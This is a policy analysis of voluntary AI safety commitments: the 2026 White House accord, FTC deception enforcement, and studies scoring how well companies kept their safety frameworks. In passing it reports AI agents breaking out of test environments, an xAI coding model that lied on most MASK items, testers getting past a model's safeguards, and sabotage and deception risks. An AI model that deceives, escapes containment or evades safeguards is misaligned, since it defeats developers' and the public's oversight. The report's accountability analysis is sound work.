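When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." On Abbott and colleagues' scale, a purely moral obligation is not a legal obligation. It can still influence a company that worries about its reputation with customers, staff or the president, who also signed the agreement. Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other", but the accord gives no company the right to inspect another.

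#### The reception

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility and new audits. He called this far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He may well be right about international agreements, given how the summits went. But his comparison leaves out a domestic law, which Congress could pass without waiting for China or anyone else.

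Ben Buchanan, who helped write a similar set of voluntary commitments for the Biden administration in 2023, told Sanger that the drafters had known pledges alone would not be enough. Biden therefore followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan thinks the case for government action is clearer now that the models are much more capable. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by large technology companies a proven failure, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

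A more specific objection is that the accord changes nothing. AI Central claims that every frontier laboratory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the companies had versions of these safeguards in the summer of 2026, when their agents were breaking out of test environments. Sanger also concludes that, by the companies' own account, the existing safeguards failed. An auditor with real access might have caught some of these failures earlier, but the accord doesn't guarantee that access.

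Sanger credits the accord with one advance over the 2023 commitments. He reports that companies agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm during development, and Amodei had proposed something like this earlier in September. However, the third layer, as Free Press Journal quotes it, calls only for companies to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, who might visit only once a year.

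Supporters of the accord like its general design. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. National Law Review focuses more on its use as a template. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. This could lead to co-regulation, in which Congress could require audits and board oversight, regulators could set minimum standards for auditors, and companies could work out the technical detail. AI Central sees the same suggestion as an opportunity for six large companies to draft the rules that their smaller rivals will have to follow.

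### Enforcing a promise as a deceptive practice

The accord has no penalty of its own, but a company that breaks it might face one under American consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can therefore take action against a company for misleading people about its product, even if no law required the company to promise anything. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had falsely told users their messages would disappear.

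According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would have to prove that there is a representation, omission or practice, that it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision. Implied claims and half-truths count, as National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains, and misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough.

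The FTC would have a fairly easy case against a signatory of the accord that advertised its chatbot as independently audited but had never hired an auditor, because the advertisement would be a false statement about the present. If the company had signed the accord but advertised nothing and hired nobody, the FTC would have to show that reasonable consumers took the signature to mean that audits were happening, and that this affected their choice. The accord would help the FTC a little, because it presents the four layers as a reason for customers and the public to have confidence in the technology, but its lack of a deadline would help the company.

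In a harder case, a company hires an auditor and runs its controls in good faith, but its model still breaks into someone else's network. The failed safeguard doesn't by itself mean the company lied. The FTC makes a similar distinction in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026 on AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. Under the proposal, errors caused by the limits of the technology do not by themselves violate Section 5, but deliberate, undisclosed distortion may. The proposal isn't binding, and it concerns accuracy and political slant rather than catastrophic risk. But it treats AI companies as having *implicitly* promised consumers accurate answers, and if the FTC is willing to enforce an implicit promise, it would find it hard to justify ignoring a signed commitment.

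The weakness of this approach is that it punishes dishonesty rather than dangerous conduct. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a company can avoid liability under the proposed policy by being truthful about its model's aims, provided it doesn't bury the disclosure in its terms of service. By the same logic, a developer that openly abandons its audits deceives nobody after announcing it. Deception law also encourages companies to make vague promises. A cautious company lawyer would delete a promise that a named auditor will report by March, because it is easy to check, and keep a promise of "robust" controls, because it is almost impossible to disprove.

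The ban on unfair practices applies even when a company has made no promise. Zheng (2026), in *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法*, a commentary in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, explains that the FTC could instead look for substantial harm that ordinary consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. That test might suit a case where a model leaked users' data, but it fits less well where the victim is another company or the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

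Penalties usually come late as well. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

#### Whether anyone has tried it

The FTC has begun to investigate, but it has not established that any developer broke a safety promise. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, it confirmed that it was examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had misled consumers about the potential harms of their products. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency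 wants to compare the companies' public statements with what they knew. As of 25 October, the FTC had announced no findings or penalties, Zheng wrote.

State governments have gone further. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The Florida Attorney General has also sued, accusing OpenAI of falsely assuring users that its product was safe.

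These suits test whether a general claim of safety can be deceptive, and most of the harms they allege are to individual users. A court might accept that theory but hesitate to apply it to a risk threshold in a safety framework, since few consumers have read one. Even so, if the states win, it will be riskier for a company to break any public safety claim. Arkansas's demand for a pause also shows that a state can use a consumer law older than the technology to at least ask a court for something close to direct control over development.

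Enforcement also depends on who holds office. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, so enforcing it is up to the FTC. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's AI task force. According to Zheng, Ferguson favours applying existing law to developers and opposes new requirements that only the largest companies could meet. The accord's signatories can't know how a future chairman would treat their promise, and that uncertainty may give them some incentive to keep it.

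### Three mixed cases

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they meet their mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. This is co-regulation, with a choice about how to comply. In *The Week in AI Governance*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to sign the code, that xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety, and that Meta had refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show that it does so in some other way.

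California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides much of the framework's content. The criminologist John Braithwaite called this kind of arrangement "enforced self-regulation" in the 1980s. It gives a regulator something definite to enforce even when nobody in government knows enough to write the rule. However, a company that expects to be punished for breaking its framework has a reason to write an undemanding one.

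A government can also put a duty in a contract. Executive Order 14319 barred federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice truth and accuracy to "ideological agendas". An agency could require audits or tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, though the order itself isn't a safety rule in the sense of the Seoul pledge. A developer can decline the duty by not selling to the government, but once it signs the contract, the duty is legally binding and the agency can enforce it. How freely a company can decline depends on how much it needs the sale.

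### When a pledge constrains more than a law

A statute could require developers to take "reasonable care" with frontier models without giving any agency the staff to check. Companies could not opt out, but they could defend almost any practice as reasonable, and nobody would check until something had gone wrong.

A company could instead make a voluntary pledge that names its auditor, lists the dangerous capabilities the auditor will test for, and commits the company to publishing the report before each release and holding back any model that fails. Outsiders could spot a breach within days, and the promise would be specific enough for the FTC to act on. While it stands, this pledge constrains an ordinary release decision more than the statute does. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the pledge is weak on obligation but strong on precision and delegation, the reverse of the statute.

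The pledge's weakness is that the company can withdraw it the same week it gets a bad auditor's report. The statute would remain, and courts might gradually give "reasonable care" a firmer meaning. The last column of this table is therefore especially relevant to anyone who wants a commitment to survive a bad test result. The final two rows are the imagined cases.

| Case | May a company decline? | Who writes the content? | How precise is it? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | Can the company withdraw? |
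|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Shared text; each company sets its thresholds | Mixed | The company; outsiders optional | Damage to reputation; possibly a deception case | Yes |
| White House accord | Yes | Shared text; companies to develop the standards | Low | Internal team, an auditor the company chooses, board committee | The same | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but not the AI Act | Experts, with input from industry | Fairly high | EU regulators | Harder to show compliance; fines possible under the Act | From the code, not the Act |
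| California's SB 53 | No, if the law covers it | Law sets the topics; company writes the framework | Depends on the framework | The company; state authorities can investigate | Civil penalties | No, but it can revise the framework |
| Federal contract term | Yes, by not selling | The government | Depends on the contract | The purchasing agency | Contract remedies, including loss of the sale | Only as the contract allows |
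| Vague law without inspectors | No | Legislature | Low | Nobody, until harm occurs | Possible lawsuit after the harm | No |
| Precise, audited pledge | Yes | The company | High | Named outside auditor, in public | Quick exposure; a stronger deception case | Yes |

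## Whether companies have kept their pledges

A company can publish an excellent safety framework and then ignore it, so a pledge like the one made in Seoul needs three separate tests: whether the company published the promised document, whether the document includes what the company promised to put in it, and whether the company does what it wrote. Anyone can check that the document exists, and a patient reader can check its contents. Checking the company's conduct usually requires access to information inside the company, which few outsiders have.

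Most of the research therefore covers publication and content. The largest American developers do well on publication, but content is weaker at almost every company. The evidence on conduct comes mainly from a few cases in which a company's own documents revealed a problem.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises, scores sixteen companies on how well they carried out an older set of pledges. Fifteen of them made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 on product safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024.

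The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if its public documents showed it had done what was promised, and 0 otherwise.

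That made 480 scores, one for each company on each indicator. Two researchers scored each one independently and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

The researchers used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, safety frameworks and model cards (developers' summaries of a model's abilities, tests and limits). They excluded leaks and press reports because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score by deciding what to publish.

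The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, having met 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50%. Six more companies scored between 37% and 47%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

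The averages for each commitment vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% | Half the companies make no audio or visual models and got credit anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reports what its models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering trust and safety teams |
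| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

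The last row has two averages because the paper gives the data company Palantir 0% on weight security in the text but 100% in the detailed results. Weight security has the lowest average either way. The highest average, for watermarking, drops to 84% when only the eight companies that make audio or visual models are counted, but it is still the best result for any commitment.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge may partly have described what those companies already did. The study has no scores from before the pledge, so it can't show how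 much the pledge changed companies' behavior.

### Silence or inaction

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but didn't publish the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but not describe its precautions, because the description would help a thief. It may also have given a government information that it isn't free to make public.

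How much a company's silence matters depends on the commitment. A company that promised to report its safety tests and has published no report has broken its promise. Silence is almost as strong evidence of a broken promise on the reporting of flaws by outsiders, which the White House text wanted companies to encourage with bounties or prizes. Researchers can't respond to a bounty they have never heard of, and a company has every reason to advertise one. Silence is the weakest evidence on weight security, so although that commitment has the lowest score in the study, the 34% for outside reporting is probably more damaging.

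Wang and colleagues accept that disclosing everything about how model weights are secured could weaken that security. But they point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator in this area, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, ran into the same problem. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices, and most sent one, but for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Anthropic had the second-highest score in the White House study, so a company's failure to answer one questionnaire is weak evidence of how it behaves.

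High scores can also be misleading. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A score of 1 normally means that a company has described a practice, not that an outsider has seen the company carry it out.

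The researchers also rejected some of the companies' claims that they had complied. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the commitment on outside reporting, but never specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta cited its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers thought companies should share more than what is public.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that seek such pledges. Each pledge should state precisely what its goal is and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. Commitments should fit the company's role, because it makes little sense to ask a firm that trains no models to secure its model weights. Companies should also have to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did and what they changed as a result. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that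 lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken, which any other signatory could copy with little effort.

The Seoul pledge, agreed ten months after the first White House commitments, improved on them in one respect by requiring companies to publish a specific document by a specific date. It is therefore easy to check whether they published it.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

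METR's list from soon after the Paris summit has eleven published frameworks. Ten came from original signatories, of which there were sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft. The eleventh came from Magic, one of the four late signatories. Of the other original signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

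Ten of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline if a draft counts, and nine if it doesn't. In its latest full count, from December 2025, METR found twelve frameworks among the twenty signatories. Nvidia's was the only one added in the ten months after the deadline, although xAI had replaced its draft. In a later copy of METR's list, six signatories are still listed without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

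Nearly all the signatories that published a safety framework did so by the Paris summit, the pledge's only deadline. The deadline seems to have motivated the companies that cared about meeting it.

Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them since February 2026. The Seoul pledge allows revisions, but anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy must first find out which version applied when it released a given model.

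### What the frameworks contain

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, built a tracker that gives each company a letter grade on the Seoul commitments. The group says the tracker assesses progress across five key components. The grades reflect the group's own judgment of the quality of the written policies and, where there is evidence, of how well companies have carried them out.

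The Midas Project (2025) announced the first results nine days after the deadline. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. By METR's list, only six had failed to publish a framework for severe risks, so at least four companies had published one that the Midas Project found incomplete. It named Meta and xAI among them. It considered every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several frameworks with addressing the dangers that most worry safety researchers, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

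Meta published its framework on time but promised little in it. The company commits to protecting dangerous models from theft only as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The second condition lets Meta decide that a protection is too expensive.

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks using a simpler method, listing nine common elements and recording which frameworks included each one. Six companies' frameworks included all nine: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three frameworks (Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's) had no capability thresholds, and four had no conditions for halting development. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, but it is harder to see how a framework with no conditions for halting development could satisfy the promise to stop.

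*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tries to measure how good each element is, which a count of elements can't show. It assesses the same number of frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score only 54%, but that is still three times the median score, so most of the frameworks could improve a great deal by copying what competitors already do.

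These criteria are stricter than the Seoul pledge, which did not require companies to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. A framework could score badly and still contain everything the company had agreed to include. But the paper also found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The newest independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It evaluates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity), governance, and information sharing.

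The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies about matters they rarely publish, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu) replied. Seven outside experts, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area. The experts chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

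Anthropic received the report's highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Meta had improved since the previous edition, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had done worse. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

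The index is useful for comparing companies, but its overall grade doesn't measure whether they kept their promises, because the Seoul commitments are only one of its 37 indicators. Others concern military contracts, lobbying and legal form. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a given model performs in use.

The index also reflects the views of the organisation behind it. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and it gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which it organised. A company could lose marks on both even if it had kept every promise. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers behind a C agreed or were widely split.

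Even so, the index supports the other studies' findings about content. Its reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The frameworks had become fuller, but they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. Mistral still needed to publish a full framework.

### xAI on the three tests

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the original pledge, and its record is public enough to score.

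On publication, xAI missed the deadline but complied later. It had a document out in February 2025, but this was a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as consisting largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August 2025, six months after the date agreed in Seoul. (Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project's newsletter, so this account comes from a critic.)

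The content of xAI's framework partly fulfills its pledge. METR found six of its nine common elements in the framework, including thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting a release. The framework lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. xAI sets numerical limits, which most of its competitors avoid, but describes them as thresholds that it "may utilize".

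The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. They saw no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and considered the thresholds non-binding in effect. This partly conflicts with METR's assessment, which credited the framework with conditions for halting a release. But METR was recording whether the framework mentions such conditions, while the reviewers were asking whether those conditions would actually stop a release.

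In the best-documented case, xAI failed to keep its pledge. Its August framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

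That defence has some logic, since a programmer may care less about a model's honesty in conversation. But xAI could have included an exception for coding models when it published the framework the week before. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, which often act on a user's computer with little supervision. Users have good reason to want a truthful account of what such a model did. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit, at 49%.

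Outsiders could identify this breach because xAI had set a precise limit and published a score that exceeded it. This makes it hard to rank companies fairly by known violations, because violations are easiest to find at the company with the clearest rules.

### Disputes without a referee

Two other cases that Gallagher describes are harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods.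 It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

Even as OpenAI interprets it, the framework has a serious gap. Its safeguards take effect when a model is found to have an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure, so a model could acquire the ability without triggering them.

Google's case the same month was about what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further tests and that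 they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects the new mode had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

If Gallagher is right, the public had access to a new frontier model for a week while Google was citing tests of the old one. But Gallagher's claim is an inference from timing and test scores, and Google may have done all the testing it promised. Someone with access to Google's internal records could probably settle the question quickly. No independent body had that access or was responsible for resolving such disputes before a release.

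### Who can see what a company does

Academics and campaigners can publish what they find, but they mostly see what companies choose to release. Employees see far more, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from talking about it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies.

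#### Government testing by invitation

Government institutes can see unreleased models if the developer lets them. Britain's institute, founded around the time of the Bletchley summit and now called the AI Security Institute, tests models with developers' permission. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

The American AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, these gave it direct access to the companies' models to assess their risks. Of the sixteen companies they studied, the researchers gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with the government. All sixteen belonged to a consortium that the institute ran, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share non-public information.

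An institute can publish results that embarrass a developer. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released the results of their joint pre-launch tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The results came out about four weeks after the model went on sale, so users had no warning before the launch.

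Such testing can show whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, and sometimes whether its safeguards hold. It reveals much less about how the company made its decision. A tester who works only with the model can't tell whether managers ignored a warning from their own staff, or whether employees had been using the model for months. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely. A test arranged shortly before public release comes too late to check whether a company has done this.

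The American order of 2 June 2026 also lets companies choose whether to give the government access to their models before release. As a result, outside checks are easiest to avoid for the companies with the weakest safety practices, which need them most.

The American government has stronger powers for other purposes. Also in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its public release. The order came under an export-control directive that cited national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The government could halt a release without a voluntary pledge, but such an order doesn't let an examiner see how the company tested the model.

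#### Evaluators chosen by the company

Companies also invite private organisations to test their models. Future of Life Institute reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it worked with diverse outside testers. The company decides how long the testers get, which version of the model they use and what background information they receive.

A company may also control what outside testers publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public report. Companies have a legitimate reason to check such reports, because the details of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But readers can't tell whether a company asked to remove a sentence because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

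The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't settle how much access they would get. Promises made earlier in September 2026 went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

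An evaluator embedded in a company, who attended meetings and read test results as they arrived, could answer questions that a visiting tester can't. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. An embedded evaluator would know if leaders had overruled the safety staff, and could have told Google's critics which model was running in February 2026.

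The public would benefit only if evaluators could tell someone outside the company what they found. In the United States, government bank examiners work inside the largest banks all year and keep most of their findings secret, which the public tolerates because supervisors can order a bank to change its behaviour. An evaluator embedded under a company's voluntary promise has no such power. If the company can also veto what the evaluator publishes, or end the arrangement after a bad report, the evaluator can do little more than try to persuade it.

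## The promise to stop when risk is too high

Even an evaluator with full access can only compare a company's decisions with the rules the company set for itself. The most demanding of these is the promise developers made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below their threshold. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon an expensive model while its competitors went on selling theirs.

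### What the clause requires

The promise is weaker than it sounds because, in AGORA's copy of the pledge, the outright commitment to stop applies only when safeguards "cannot be applied" to bring the risk down. A developer can usually argue that the right safeguard is possible but unfinished, and then keep training the model as long as it judges that training alone won't take the risk over the threshold.

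Companies can also revise the promise to stop, because the preamble allows them to change their approach to any of the pledge's eight paragraphs. Read literally, this lets a company withdraw the promise, explain why and remain a signatory.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much a risk estimate depends on who makes it. Suppose a developer pledges not to release a model with more than a 1% chance of enabling, within a year, a biological attack that kills at least a thousand people. Its staff estimate a 20% chance that a serious attacker will get past the new model's filters, and a 10% chance that this attacker will then succeed because of the model's help. Multiplying these gives a 2% risk, twice the limit.

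The developer could add safeguards, such as better filters and identity checks, that might cut the attacker's chance of getting through from 20% to 8%. The risk would then fall to 0.8%, and the developer could release the model. This serves the purpose of the pledge, because the released model is safer than the one the company tested.

The company could also estimate the risk again. Perhaps a new trial, in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with the model's help, suggests that an attacker would succeed only 4% of the time. The estimated risk is again 0.8%, though nobody has changed the model. That may be reasonable, since the original 10% was partly a guess and better evidence should replace it. But a company over its limit has a strong reason to look for mistakes that made the estimate too high, and it would be less likely to pay for a second trial if the first estimate had come out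 at 0.8%. A careful developer could reduce this bias by writing down in advance which results would raise or lower its estimate.

The company could instead raise the threshold from 1% to 3%. The model would be as dangerous as before, but the company would accept more danger. There might be an argument for this, for instance that the model will also speed up work on vaccines. But the company was supposed to weigh such benefits when it chose 1%, before it had a finished product to sell. The shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul could have made this move harder, but governments never produced them.

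The 2% estimate is also very uncertain. If the chance of getting past the filters could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, and the chance of success from 2% to 25%, then the risk is between 0.1% and 10%. A company could release the model if it used the low end of that range, but the high end would be ten times its limit. The Seoul text doesn't specify which figure to compare with the threshold, and it doesn't limit the total risk from all developers. If five companies each released a model with exactly a 1% risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 4.9%.

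### Thresholds without percentages

Most real frameworks describe what a model can do rather than set a figure like the 1% in this example. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology, as METR quotes it, applies if a model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". The company has to decide what counts as enabling, how skilled the expert must be and how dangerous the threat must be.

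A company facing a capability threshold can likewise add safeguards, test the model again, or rewrite the description of the ability. Anthropic has rewritten parts of its policy several times. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would prompt further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. It had come to think that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require the higher standard. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of changes that in May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A year later it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon "to better track the threat model of concern".

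Any of these changes may have been right. Anthropic deserves some credit for logging them, since outsiders can at least see that the commitment has changed. But they can't tell from the log whether Anthropic changed it because of new evidence or for convenience.

Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. Anthropic treats a model as able to accelerate AI research dangerously if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might refer to how fast AI systems improve or to how productive researchers become. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant how fast AI systems improve. The difference matters because, if computing power was holding researchers back, they could become twice as productive well before AI progress doubled in speed.

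Testing doesn't always settle the matter either. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in a model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Both companies took some precautions without waiting for proof, which the Seoul text doesn't require but which is probably the best way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well.

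### How the frameworks word the halt

Of the four leading American developers, Meta has the bluntest wording. In the version of its commitment METR collected in December 2025, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI's wording is more conditional. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the "High" level in any of these areas until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

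The strength of that promise depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also welcomes the attention OpenAI gives to the risks of using a misaligned model inside the company.

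Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 the company added a tier of "tracked" levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before the company deploys a model broadly. Requiring the people who want to release a model to show that it is safe enough is better than requiring someone else to prove it dangerous, but the people who approve the safety case work for the same company.

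#### What happens if a rival goes ahead

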